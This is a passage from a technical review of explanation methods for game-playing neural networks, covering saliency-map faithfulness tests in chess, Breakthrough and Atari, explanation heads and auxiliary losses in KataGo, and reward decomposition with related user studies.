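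They repeated the measurement after removing from each position one random piece that the experts had left unmarked, and again after removing a piece that SARFA had rated unimportant. The AUC was 0.92 both times, so the maps are fairly stable when an unimportant piece is removed.

Agreement with experts measures a saliency map's plausibility, not its faithfulness to Stockfish. The experts marked what they saw as the point of each puzzle without examining Stockfish, so a faithful map would have had a lower AUC wherever Stockfish's move depended on something they overlooked.

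Experts can also agree more easily about which pieces matter in a puzzle, because each puzzle has a single solution, usually based on a recognised tactic that involves a few pieces. They would probably disagree more about ordinary games, where many moves improve a position slightly without any tactic.

The rules of chess can replace the experts for some questions. Mücke and Pfahler (2022) published 30 million positions in *Check Mate*, with marks computed from the rules. In a checkmate, for example, they marked every piece whose removal would end the mate. These marks explain only why a king is or is not in check or checkmate. The rules do not determine why a player should prefer one move to another in an ordinary position.

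### Empty squares

SARFA scores a piece by removing it, so an empty square gets no score. This is a serious limitation in chess and Go, where moves often depend on open space. In the mating example from the start, White's rook can reach e8 only because the e-file is empty. SARFA can mark the rook and Black's pawns, but not the empty file. Puri and colleagues acknowledge this, and Pálsson also criticises it.

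Puri and colleagues suggest that future work add pieces to empty squares. How important a square looks would then depend on the piece added. Adding a black pawn on f6 would make the square look irrelevant because the pawn would not prevent the mate, but a black knight there would make it look decisive because it could capture the rook on e8. Any piece on e5 would block the rook and make its move to e8 illegal, so the formula would have no Q-value for that move.

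Some later methods score empty space. Feng and Li (2023), in *A Computer Game Decision Interpretation Method Based on Salient Features*, adapt specificity and relevance to the board game Surakarta and to Mahjong. They treat empty points as features of a Surakarta position but don't specify how to alter them. They also report that Liu, Zhang and Diao obtained more complete saliency maps for chess in 2021 by including blank regions.

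### Removing a piece changes the legal moves

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) points out that SARFA has no perturbation method of its own. It scores the effect of a change, but the researcher has to choose the change. SARFA's formula therefore cannot correct for a removal that produces a strange position.

The formula also assumes that the same moves are available before and after a piece is removed. In the mating example, White has 20 legal moves. Removing White's pawn on g2 takes away that pawn's two moves and lets the king move to g2, leaving 19. The king's new move had no share before the removal, so the formula, taken literally, makes D infinite and the pawn's score 0, whatever the pawn contributed. Anyone applying SARFA has to restrict the comparison to moves that exist in both positions or assign the missing ones a value. Removing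 a queen may eliminate a dozen moves or more, and the shares of the remaining moves then rise even if the differences between their Q-values stay the same.

Puri and colleagues skip every removal that would produce an illegal position, so kings never receive a score. When it is White's turn, a white piece standing between a white rook and Black's king doesn't receive one either, because removing it would leave Black in check with White to move. Such a piece can be the key to the position, since moving it uncovers an attack on the king.

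*Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (2025) describes one way to handle these illegal positions. The method uses Shapley values to divide White's estimated chance of winning among the pieces. It never removes the kings, but unlike SARFA, it removes the other pieces in groups. If a removal makes the position illegal, the program switches the side to move, and if that fails, it counts the position as a draw. Both repairs affect the scores, because having the move is often a large advantage and a default draw is assigned without evaluating the pieces. The method explains how the engine rates the position, not why it chose a particular move.

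The thesis *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations* adapts LIME, a method that alters an input many times and fits a simple model to the outputs. The adapted method alters a chess position by moving pieces to other squares as well as removing them. Moving the king a square or two keeps it on the board, so the king can receive a score. On 102 puzzles, the adapted method performed about as well as existing ones.

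*Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) argues that even moving a single piece usually changes the nature of a chess position, though the board looks almost the same. If so, the Q-values after a perturbation describe a different chess problem, and comparing them with the original Q-values does little to explain the original choice. The paper instead proposes a map that the network learns during training and that marks the parts of the input the chess player needs.

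## Tests of whether saliency maps are right

Researchers usually can't check a saliency map against the true reasons for a network's move, because those reasons are what the map is supposed to reveal. They can do so only for players built to have a known reason, such as the ones that Greydanus and colleagues trained with hint pixels. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) points out that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only in that experiment. For ordinary players, researchers have to work out what else should be true if a map is right, and test that.

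### Claims about Atari players

Atrey and colleagues first looked at how other researchers had used saliency maps. In a set of 90 papers, they found 11 that used maps as evidence about a player's behaviour, making 46 claims in total. In all 46, the researchers treated the marked areas as the player's focus, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of what the player was doing. The researchers gave further experimental evidence for only three claims (7%). For one, they collected more maps from further games. For the other two, they altered the picture, for example by adding an object, and watched how the player responded.

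No experiment could have refuted some of the claims. One was that a player had noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation would show that a network had not "misunderstood" something. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend stating claims in a fixed form: if the map marks certain objects, the player has learned to represent a certain thing, and this leads to a certain behaviour. In this form, the popular claim about Breakout is that if the map marks the bricks, the player has learned to recognise a half-finished tunnel, and this leads it to move the paddle to send the ball there.

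Atrey and colleagues tested this claim with Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets a researcher set the position of every object. Toybox draws the screen from the altered game, so the picture is one that the game could produce. If the player recognises tunnels, the tunnel should be salient wherever it is. When they shifted the whole pattern of bricks sideways, the tunnel's saliency fell if the bricks moved left and rose if they moved right. The paddle was on the right, which might have explained the difference, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left. The saliency still did not follow the tunnel, and it depended heavily on where on the screen the tunnel was.

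This refutes the general claim that the player aims at tunnels, but it does not show that the map was wrong about the network. A network that had always dug its tunnel in one place might respond only to a gap there, and an accurate map would then mark a gap only there. The mistake would be to infer from the importance of those pixels that the player understands tunnels.

Another claim came from watching saliency maps of Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. Enemies close to the player seemed more salient, as if the player had learned to watch for nearby danger. Atrey and colleagues tested this by comparing each enemy's saliency with its distance from the player over 1,000 frames. The correlations for the five enemies were weak, ranging from −0.30 to 0.12. When the researchers moved enemies closer or further away, the correlations shrank to between −0.06 and 0.04, and none was distinguishable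 from zero.

In the third case, Amidar, the maps were partly right. They often marked the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed number in four ways, such as freezing it or replacing it with a random number every few steps. All four changes affected the player's results, usually because it died early, so it did depend on the score display, as the maps suggested. But some changes did much more damage than others, while the score's saliency stayed almost the same for all of them, so the maps gave no indication of how the player used the score.

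### Removing pieces in Breakthrough

In a board game, a researcher can remove a piece that a map marks as important and see who wins. Pálsson and his supervisor Yngvi Björnsson did this with the game Breakthrough in *Evaluating Interpretability Methods for DNNs in Game-Playing Agents* (2022). Each side starts with two rows of identical pieces. A piece moves one square forward, straight or diagonally, and captures only diagonally. The first player to get a piece to the far side wins. They used AlphaZero's method to train a network on 630,000 games it played against itself on a small board of six rows and five columns.

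They mapped only the value output, so their results concern why the network prefers one side and do not show whether a map can explain the choice of a move.

The two researchers compared seven methods. Occlusion removes one piece at a time and records the change in value. LIME and Shapley sampling remove many different combinations of pieces. The other four work inside the network: the plain gradient, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one) and Gradient SHAP (which uses gradients to approximate Shapley values).

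The first test used 10,000 positions from partly finished games. The program played each one out against itself, then did so again without the piece that a method had ranked highest for the side to move. In positions that the network rated as roughly even, the side to move won 51% of games with no piece removed. The table shows how often it won without its highest-ranked or lowest-ranked piece.

| Method | Won without highest-ranked piece | Won without lowest-ranked piece |
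|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 31% | 46% |
| LIME | 34% | 55% |
| DeepLIFT | 35% | 45% |
| Gradient SHAP | 36% | 54% |
| Shapley sampling | 38% | 58% |
| Integrated gradients | 38% | 43% |
| Gradient | 49% | 52% |

The plain gradient clearly failed, since removing the piece it marked as most important made almost no difference. The gaps between the other methods are less certain. The researchers divided the positions into nine groups by value, so if the groups were equal in size, each percentage rests on about 1,100 games and could be off by about three points. Occlusion also had an advantage because the test repeats the operation that produces an occlusion map, which is to remove a piece and look for the largest loss.

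The side to move won more often after the piece that Shapley sampling ranked lowest was removed. Pálsson suggests that this is related to zugzwang, in which a player has to move but would rather not. Forcing the opponent into zugzwang is a standard tactic in Breakthrough, and removing an unimportant piece may help a player avoid it.

In the second test, the two researchers took positions four single moves before the end of a game and, without removing anything, checked how strongly each map marked the piece that was about to reach the far side. LIME and Shapley sampling gave this piece high scores, and occlusion came last. A likely reason is the two-rook problem described earlier. If a second piece could also break through, removing the first changes the value very little, so occlusion gives it a low score.

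The third test removed the side's pieces one after another, starting with the least important. If the ranking is good, the side should keep winning for as long as possible. LIME and Shapley sampling again did best, while occlusion and the plain gradient did notably worse. Occlusion is therefore good at finding the one piece whose removal hurts the side most, but poor at ranking the others. A researcher who ran only the first test would have judged it the best method.

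Playing the games out is an imperfect test of faithfulness because it measures whether a piece matters to the result rather than to the network's choice of move. If a dangerous piece had no influence on the network's move, a faithful map would leave it unmarked, but removing the piece could still change who wins. The map would then fail the test because of the network's mistake.

Pálsson and Björnsson also trained a simple model to predict a piece's saliency from facts such as its row, whether another piece supported it and how many captures it could make. The row was the most important predictor for all three methods whose results they show. A rule that marked the most advanced pieces without using the network might therefore have passed some of these tests too, but they did not compare the methods with such a rule.

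### Randomising the network's weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed testing a saliency map by replacing the network's learned weights with random ones and computing the map again. If the map hardly changes, it hardly depends on what the network learned. For example, a map that marked every piece on a chessboard might look sensible, but it would fail this test because it would be the same for a strong network and an untrained one.

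Their simplest example is the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient map is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂). With weights of 5 and 0.1, the map marks the first input. If those weights are replaced with random values of 0.3 and 2, it marks the second, so the method passes. In a deep network, the researchers randomise the layers one after another, starting with the output layer, or randomise only one layer. In a companion test, they train a second network on data with shuffled labels and compare its maps with those of the original.

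*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, two relatives of the gradient map, among the methods that failed. But the choice of test images can also cause a failure. If a picture contains only one object, a random network may respond mostly to that object, as the trained network does, and their maps will look alike even if the method works. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the right answer. Guided Backpropagation passed on these pictures because its maps marked the object that mattered to the trained network and clearly differed from its maps for a random network.

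Huber, Limmer and André ran the first such test on several perturbation methods in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. They trained Deep Q-Networks on Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout and compared the maps on 1,000 screens from each game. The five methods were Greydanus and colleagues' blurring method, SARFA, LIME, occlusion with black squares, and RISE, which covers random parts of the screen many times and scores each pixel by the average output when that pixel was visible.

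Most of the maps changed considerably when the researchers randomised the weights. The main exception was Greydanus and colleagues' method, whose maps changed little when they randomised the output layer. This is a serious fault, since the output layer has the most direct effect on the choice of move. To find the cause, the researchers changed one part of the method at a time. Using black circles instead of blurring made little difference. Scoring only the chosen move, instead of adding up the changes for all moves, made the maps depend much more on the output layer. Puri and colleagues had criticised the older method for taking all moves into account, and this measurement supports their criticism.

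LIME's result was probably a false alarm. LIME divides each screen into fixed segments and gives every pixel in a segment the same score, so the segment edges are in the same places for any network. One of the three similarity measures responds to edges, so it can be high even when the segments' scores differ.

Huber, Limmer and André say that the test identifies methods that do not work at all but does not measure how well the others work.

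### Uncovering the screen step by step

The same researchers also compared the methods with an insertion test. It starts with a fully covered screen and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the screen, beginning with those the map ranks highest. If the map is right, the output for the player's original move should rise quickly. The map's score is the area under the curve of that output as the screen is uncovered.

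A move's Q-value can be high because the situation is good in general or because the move itself is good. Huber, Limmer and André therefore measured both the Q-value and the advantage, which is the move's Q-value minus the general value of the situation. They ran each version once with black as the cover and once with random pixels. These are the average scores for Pac-Man, with randomly generated maps as a baseline.

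| Output and cover | Occlusion | Greydanus and colleagues | SARFA | RISE | Random maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value, black | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Advantage, black | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Q-value, random pixels | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| Advantage, random pixels | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.22 |

With a black cover, occlusion was best for the Q-value and SARFA was best for the advantage. The SARFA result fits the method's purpose of explaining a single move. None of the SARFA maps the researchers looked at marked the displayed score, which is a good indicator of how the game is going, while the other methods regularly marked it.

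With random pixels as the cover, occlusion and SARFA both did worse than random maps because of the perturbations used to make their maps. When the researchers made occlusion maps with grey squares instead of black ones, the score for the Q-value with random pixels rose from 0.54 to 2.98. When they used Greydanus and colleagues' blurring in SARFA, its score for the advantage rose from −0.74 to 1.12. But with a black cover, both methods then fell to about the level of random maps. The network and the screens stayed the same, so changing the perturbation was enough to turn a good map into a useless one or the reverse.

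LIME did best on most measures in Breakout but not in the other three games. No method did well on every measure.

Some scores are also suspiciously large. The researchers divided each Q-value by the Q-value of the complete screen. If the area under the curve is an average over the steps, as seems likely from the numbers, a score of 3.08 means that the partly covered Pac-Man screens had Q-values averaging about three times that of the complete screen. That could happen if the ghosts were still covered, for example. A high score would then show that the map had found pixels that raise the Q-value, which is different from finding the pixels that led to the original move.

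### Positions that never occur in play

Training shapes a network's output only for inputs like those it was trained on, which don't include half-black Pac-Man screens. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls a model's behaviour on inputs unlike its training data extrapolation, and says that perturbation methods wrongly assume this behaviour is meaningful.

Legal chess positions can have the same problem. Suppose a network has learned from strong games in which a side without a queen has usually given it up for a dangerous attack. If a researcher deletes the queen from a quiet position, the network may rate that side as if it had the attack. The queen would then get too low a score, even though the program computed everything correctly. Zhou and colleagues measured a distortion of this kind in Go, where KataGo's estimate levelled off once they removed too many stones of one colour.

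Unusual inputs can also make the tests unreliable. If covering any part of a picture disrupts the network, its output will fall whether or not the map chose the right part. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites work by Hooker and colleagues showing that this effect alone can make a map appear faithful.

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested saliency maps for a transformer that classifies breast scans. They removed the highest-ranked parts of each scan first and measured the area under the curve of the network's confidence, where a lower number means a better map. When they painted the parts black, the best method scored 0.346 and a random ranking 0.355. When they instead blocked the network from using those parts in its attention layers, the best methods scored 0.336 and the random ranking 0.512. Painting the parts black had hidden most of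 the good maps' advantage over a random ranking. A similar test should be possible for Leela's transformers by blocking single squares, but a network that has never played with a missing square might react strangely to that too.

Atrey and colleagues distinguish several kinds of change. A distortion, such as a blur, alters the pixels but not the game. Mirroring the Breakout wall alters the game but keeps the concept being tested, because the wall still has a tunnel. They call a change "fat-handed" if it also alters something relevant that the researcher meant to leave alone. Removing a chess piece does change the game, but it is often fat-handed, because taking away a pawn also opens a file.

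Defenders of piece removal reply that it suits games better than photographs. Pálsson argues that a game position without one of its pieces is usually still a valid position, while a picture of a cat without its head is a damaged picture. In Breakthrough, captures often remove pieces. *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* adds that chess analysts have long tried to understand positions by imagining them without a certain piece. *PAWN* (2026) defines a piece's value as the drop in an engine's evaluation when that piece is removed, with the same exceptions as SARFA for kings and illegal positions.

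This reply is stronger for an engine that searches than for a network alone. A search can use the rules to play on from any legal position and show what removing the piece changes. A network without search relies only on its training, which may have included nothing like that position, even if it is legal.

Another answer is to replace the missing part with something realistic. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, filled the gap with an image generator. This made the altered pictures more plausible, and it made three existing saliency methods more accurate and less sensitive to their settings. The drawback, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes, is that someone has to check the second model as well. In chess, such a model might have to rearrange several pieces to produce a natural position, which would make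 it harder to isolate the effect of the one missing piece. Wäldchen and colleagues' approach for Connect Four avoids the extra model, but only for players trained with hidden pieces from the start.

Huber, Limmer and André conclude, more modestly, that a perturbation map describes how sensitive a player is to one type of change, and that researchers have to decide which type is meaningful for their question.

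### Saliency maps added to summaries of play

A saliency map of one screen doesn't show how a player behaves in other situations. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) therefore added saliency maps to short video summaries of a player's games and tested whether the maps helped people understand the player better.

The experiment used three trained Pac-Man players. One learned from the normal points, one earned rewards only for eating power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. Participants watched summaries of each player's games, which showed five moments with some play before and after each. Half of the participants saw randomly chosen moments, and the other half saw moments chosen by an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. It picks varied situations in which the best move has a much higher Q-value than the second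 best, so a mistake would greatly reduce the player's expected reward. Some participants in each half also saw a saliency map overlaid in green on the game.

The 133 participants predicted which player in each of the three possible pairs would score more points. They also picked the objects they thought mattered most to each player, gaining a point for each right object and losing one for each wrong object.

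| Video summary | Correct comparisons | Average score for picking objects |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 54% | 1.50 |
| Random moments with maps | 65% | 0.73 |
| Selected moments | 70% | 2.50 |
| Selected moments with maps | 71% | 2.55 |

Choosing better moments helped in both tasks, but adding maps made no significant difference in either. The gain from 54% to 65% was close to significant (p = 0.062), but with random moments, people who saw maps did worse at picking objects. Huber, Weitz and colleagues tested only whether maps improved this score, so the p-value of 0.965 suggests that maps may have lowered it. Maps seemed to help people describe the players' strategies in their own words. With selected moments, the average score for these descriptions rose from 1.50 to 2.13, though this was not quite significant (p = 0.088).

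Most participants did not mention the maps when they explained their answers. Some people in the pilot studies misread the maps, thinking that marks spread across the screen were a sign of a good player that took in a lot of information, when the player had not yet learned what was important.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues made the maps with a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score of the chosen move backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. When they randomised the network's weights, the maps did change, but they depended too little on the last layers to distinguish well between different moves. The participants therefore saw roughly which parts of the screen the network used, but little about why Pac-Man turned left instead of right. The study is evidence against adding this kind of map to a video, but it leaves open whether a map specific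 to the move would do better. Puri and colleagues' chess players did benefit from such maps, though in that study the map could act as a hint to the solution.

### Attention measured during training

More recent work relies less on looking at individual maps. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add up the saliency of all the pixels that belong to an object, such as the ball or the bricks, and average the result over 50 screens. They call an object's share of the total the player's attention to it, though the network does not need an attention mechanism. They repeat the measurement on the same 50 screens throughout training, so any change in the shares must come from the network's weights. This partly answers the worry behind the weight-randomisation test, that a map may only reflect the outlines in the picture.

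Four learning algorithms each trained ten players of Breakout. All of the players soon shifted attention from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle, and did so before their results improved. Later, players trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn Q-values, came to give about 60% of their attention to the bricks, while players trained with A2C and PPO, which learn a policy and a value, gave them about 20%.

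Beylier and colleagues then tested whether this difference mattered by changing the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN players lost almost all of their points, while the A2C and PPO players did about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score and the wall altered a similar number of pixels but had no measurable effect on any of the players, which suggests that the DQN and QR-DQN players did not fail just because the screen looked strange. The maps had correctly shown which players relied on the bricks' appearance, which was not apparent from their scores in normal games.

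A second experiment used a version of Pong with two balls. In one variant, only the first ball brought rewards. In the other, hitting the second ball back also earned rewards, and that ball received more attention. The researchers then gave 20 players from each variant 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the balls. The players mostly went for the ball that had received more attention, and swapping the balls' colours did not change this. Players from the first variant still paid some attention to the worthless ball and sometimes went for it.

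The main results for Breakout and Pong also held when Beylier and colleagues replaced LRP with gradients, SmoothGrad or perturbations. This evidence is stronger than that for most earlier claims because it combines several methods with tests of behaviour, as Atrey and colleagues had asked for. The experiments show that averages over many screens can reveal differences between groups of players, but they do not test whether the saliency map for a single move is right.

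A researcher also has to decide in advance which objects to measure, and the method has difficulty with relations between objects, such as distance or speed. The Amidar claim about nearby enemies involved such a relation. A player's total attention to enemies could be the same whether it watched the close ones or the distant ones, so a researcher would have to label them separately to notice the difference.

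## Networks with a second output for reasons

A saliency map leaves the viewer to work out the reason for a move, while an explanation head outputs one. Some heads output text, and others output numbers or a label, which are easier to check against the game.

### Training the trunk on two tasks

Training a network with a move head and an explanation head reduces a weighted sum of two losses:

L = L_move + λ · L_explanation

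The move loss includes all the terms that train the network to play, such as AlphaGo Zero's policy and value terms. The explanation loss measures how far the explanation head's output is from the reason in the training data. When the reason is a label, this loss is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the head gave to the right label. If the head gives the right label, "back-rank mate", a probability of 0.25, the explanation loss is 1.39, which adds 0.14 to the total loss when λ = 0.1.

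Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, set out which weights each loss changes. The move loss adjusts the move head and the trunk, and the explanation loss adjusts the explanation head and the trunk. Each training step therefore changes the trunk's weights θ by

Δθ = −α (∂L_move/∂θ + λ · ∂L_explanation/∂θ)

where α is the step size. A larger λ means that the reasons shape the trunk more strongly.

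Du and colleagues use a single weight, θ, to show how two tasks can agree or conflict. The move loss is (θ − 10)² and the explanation loss is θ². If θ is −20, both losses fall as θ rises, so learning to explain also improves play. If θ is 5, raising θ lowers the move loss but raises the explanation loss. Training on the move loss plus λ times the explanation loss ends at θ = 10/(1 + λ), which is 5 for λ = 1 and about 9.1 for λ = 0.1. A smaller λ therefore harms play less, because it leaves θ closer to 10, the best value for play. A real trunk has millions of weights and can often serve both tasks, so the compromise need not harm play this much.

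The right size for λ depends on the scale of the losses. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) trains the Go program KataGo on several extra tasks, with a weight of 0.15 for forecasting the opponent's reply and 0.02 for each of two loss terms for the final score. Wu calls these weights "mostly guesses". He wanted the extra tasks to produce gradients about 10 to 40% as large as those of the main tasks, enough to affect the trunk without dominating it.

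### When the second task helps or hurts play

KataGo's extra training tasks made the program stronger. Two of these tasks are predicting who will own each point of the board at the end of the game and what the final score will be. In training runs of about two days, the full program reached 1,329 Elo, and a version without these two predictions reached 1,139. Without them, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. Removing the prediction of the opponent's reply lowered the rating less, to 1,255.

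Wu suggests that the ownership forecast helps because it locates the network's errors. If the network loses a game because it misjudged one corner, the result alone indicates only that something was wrong. The ownership data shows which points it got wrong, so training can correct the error from fewer games. Wu expects the same benefit whenever the extra task is to predict a component of the main result. Ownership is such a component because in Go the points each side owns add up to the score. A label such as "fork" is not a component of the result in this way, so KataGo's gain does not show that training on reason labels would also make a player stronger.

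An extra task can also make a network play worse. Du and colleagues trained a network to play Breakout while also imitating a player whose training they had stopped early. With a fixed weight on the imitation, the network learned quickly at first, but its performance then levelled off well below that of a network trained on the game alone. Training a network to produce reasons written by people who play worse than it does might have a similar effect.

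One remedy is to compare the gradients of the move loss and the second loss at every step, and to use the second gradient only when it does not point against the first. In Breakout, a version of this rule kept the fast start and let the network keep improving. With small enough steps, training provably still reaches a local minimum of the move loss, though possibly more slowly.

However, *ForkMerge* (2023) reports that conflict between gradients is only weakly correlated with damage to the main task, and that the damage can be worse when the gradients agree closely. A conflicting task slows learning on the training data, but it can also keep the network from overfitting. The surest way to check whether the explanation head harms play is to train the network with and without it and have the two versions play each other.

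### Stopping the explanation's gradient

Researchers can avoid any effect on play by stopping the explanation's gradient before it reaches the trunk. The explanation head still learns, but the trunk's update becomes

Δθ = −α · ∂L_move/∂θ

and λ no longer affects the trunk. The network then plays exactly as it would without an explanation head.

Stopping the gradient from the explanation head to the trunk turns the head into a probe. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) uses the same technique to measure what a network's layers represent without changing them. The drawback is that the head can only use what the trunk computes for playing. If the trunk does not separate forks from pins, a small head cannot label them correctly. An unstopped gradient would push the trunk to separate them.

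The choice also affects what a researcher can conclude from an accurate explanation head. If the gradient was stopped, the information used to produce the reason was already in the trunk of a network trained only to play. Otherwise, the trunk may contain that information only because the explanation task required it. In both designs the two heads run in parallel, and deleting the explanation head after training would not change any moves, so whether its reasons can be faithful is a separate question.

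### Forecasts as reasons

A forecast is the easiest kind of reason to train on, because the rest of the game provides the right answer and nobody has to write explanations. KataGo's ownership output gives every point of the board a number between −1 (the opponent will own it) and 1 (the player to move will own it). Drawn over the board, these numbers look like a saliency map, but they show expected ownership rather than influence on the move. A point can have an ownership of 0.99 and no influence on the current choice of move.

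A commentator can turn the forecast into a reason by comparing the ownership maps after two possible moves. Suppose the ownership values of eight points in a corner average 0.7 after move A and −0.2 after move B, both from the same player's point of view. The expected score there is 8 × 0.9 = 7.2 points higher after move A, so the commentator could explain move A by saying that it secures the corner.

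*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes the forecasts of ownership and of the opponent's reply as aids to training that KataGo does not use in play. The score forecast, by contrast, takes part in the choice of move. Wu gave the search a small bonus for winning by more points:

bonus = c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b)

Here x is the final score difference, x₀ is the difference forecast for the current position, b is the width of the board and c is 0.4 for most of the main training run. On a 19×19 board, a result 10 points better than forecast earns a bonus of about 0.12, while a win is worth 2 more than a loss. The score forecast therefore matters mainly when several moves have about the same chance of winning.

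People can easily read more into a forecast than the network learned to predict. *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?* is a forum discussion about whether users should treat KataGo's average score forecast as points. KataGo's author, lightvector, offered to settle the matter by adding a training target, though this would reduce the efficiency of self-play by "several percent". An output that means exactly what users want can thus require its own training task.

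The Q-value head in Gao and colleagues' Hex network is harder to train because a game record contains only the moves the players chose, so most of the right answers are missing. The researchers filled in some of them by reasoning that if a position is lost, every move from it must lose. This assumes perfect play, but the loser of a real game may have missed a winning move, so some of the added answers are wrong. They also penalised the network when the value head's output for a position differed from the Q-value of the best move. For example, if three moves have Q-values of 0.6, −0.1 and −0.8, the position's value should be 0.6.

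The new head's errors were about as small as the value head's, and the network predicted moves as well as a version without the new head. Gao and colleagues report in their slides that the three-head program won 64.1% of its games against the strongest two-head version. The gain came from the search, which could use the Q-values of new positions before running the network on them.

These Q-values explain little about a move, because they show how much better it is than another but not in what respect. They would, however, let SARFA run with much less computation. With 20 removable pieces, a saliency map would take 21 runs of a network that outputs Q-values, instead of the 630 evaluations needed with a value head.

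### One Q-value for each kind of reward

Reward decomposition splits the Q-value into parts that people can understand. It suits games in which the player earns different kinds of reward, such as points for pellets and penalties for being caught. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, train one Q-value for each kind of reward c and add them up:

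Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a)

The player chooses the move whose parts have the highest total. The parts can come from separate networks or from heads on a shared trunk. The player needs them to compute the totals it compares, whereas it could choose a move without a parallel explanation head.

Here is an invented example from a game like Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player goes left.

| Kind of reward | Left | Right | Difference |
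|---|---|---|---|
| Pellets | 12 | 9 | +3 |
| Being caught by a ghost | −2 | −8 | +6 |
| Fruit | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Total | 10 | 5 | +5 |

Such a table becomes hard to read when there are many kinds of reward, so Juozapaitis and colleagues look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. The only disadvantage of going left is the lost fruit, worth 4, and the lower risk from ghosts is enough by itself to outweigh that loss. The short explanation is that the player goes left to avoid the ghosts, even though this means losing the fruit.

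One can test this by changing the sum. *Strategy Masking* (2025) multiplies each part by an adjustable number before adding the parts, which lets a user change the player's behaviour after training. In the example, setting the ghost part to zero gives totals of 12 for left and 13 for right, so the player goes right.

Taking part in the choice does not make a part correct as a forecast. A Q-value covers the rest of the game, so its training has to assume how the player will continue. An earlier method, Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), assumes for each kind of reward that the player will continue with the moves that are best for that reward alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead train every part towards

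r_c + γ · Q_c(s′,a⁺)

where r_c is the reward of kind c just received, s′ is the next position, a⁺ is the move with the highest total there and γ is a factor that discounts later rewards. All the parts then describe the same future. The researchers prove that this method learns the correct parts when the program stores every position in a table. The proof does not cover neural networks, but in a small grid game the networks' values came very close to the exact ones.

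In the same grid game, HRA produced a player that stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Moving up would have collected the treasure and ended the game. The part for gold was high for every other move because it was calculated as if the player would go on to collect gold elsewhere. The part for treasure was calculated as if the player would still take the treasure later. The sum included both rewards, although the player went on to collect neither. The parts therefore correctly explained why the player walked into the wall, even though they wrongly predicted what it would collect.

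The parts can also reveal a problem in a player that performs well. In Lunar Lander, the player lands a spacecraft and, to make learning easier, gets small extra rewards for things like approaching the landing pad or slowing down. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that these rewards determined almost all the choices of a player that landed safely. The penalty for crashing had hardly any influence, even close to the ground.

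*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) extends the method by also splitting each part by time, which shows when the player expects each reward. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* applies the idea to players with a separate policy. The policy picks the move, so the parts influence the choice through training rather than being summed to determine it. Someone also has to decide how to split the reward. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to do this by rewriting the reward function's code as a list of named components.

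### What people learned from maps and reward bars

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues compared reward decomposition with saliency maps. They built a simple strategy game in which a tank has to attack an object in one of four areas. The player had a separate network for each of six kinds of reward, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly forts. The researchers drew the Q-values as bars. They made the saliency maps by changing one property of an object at a time, for example turning a friend into an enemy, and recording how much each bar changed.

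The 124 participants had no training in AI. One group saw the bars, one the maps, one both and one neither. At each of 14 decision points, participants predicted the next attack and then saw the player's choice with their group's explanation, if any. The explanation came after the prediction, so it could not reveal the answer, whereas in Puri and colleagues' chess study it could. At the end, participants described in their own words how the player made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

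People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than people who saw neither (p = 0.005), but people who saw only one did not. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen bars scored higher than those who had not (p = 0.012). The evidence for a similar difference with maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

The scoring may have favoured participants who saw the bars. One of the four main ideas that earned marks was that the player tries to maximise its score, and 36 of the 46 people who mentioned it had seen the bars. The researchers had introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, so some participants may have repeated what they had been told.

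A better sign of understanding is that eight people, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed a flaw in the player. It predicted large penalties for hitting friendly forts, even when it was attacking an enemy and would almost never choose to hit a friendly fort. This happened because its learning method, SARSA, estimates the value of the player's behaviour during training, including random exploratory moves, some of which had hit friendly forts. The random moves stopped after training, but the Q-values still included their penalties. The bars correctly showed the Q-values behind the player's choice, but those values overstated the penalties it would go on to receive.

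The maps helped people notice that the player behaved differently when it was close to being destroyed. Of the 15 people who noticed this, 10 had seen maps.

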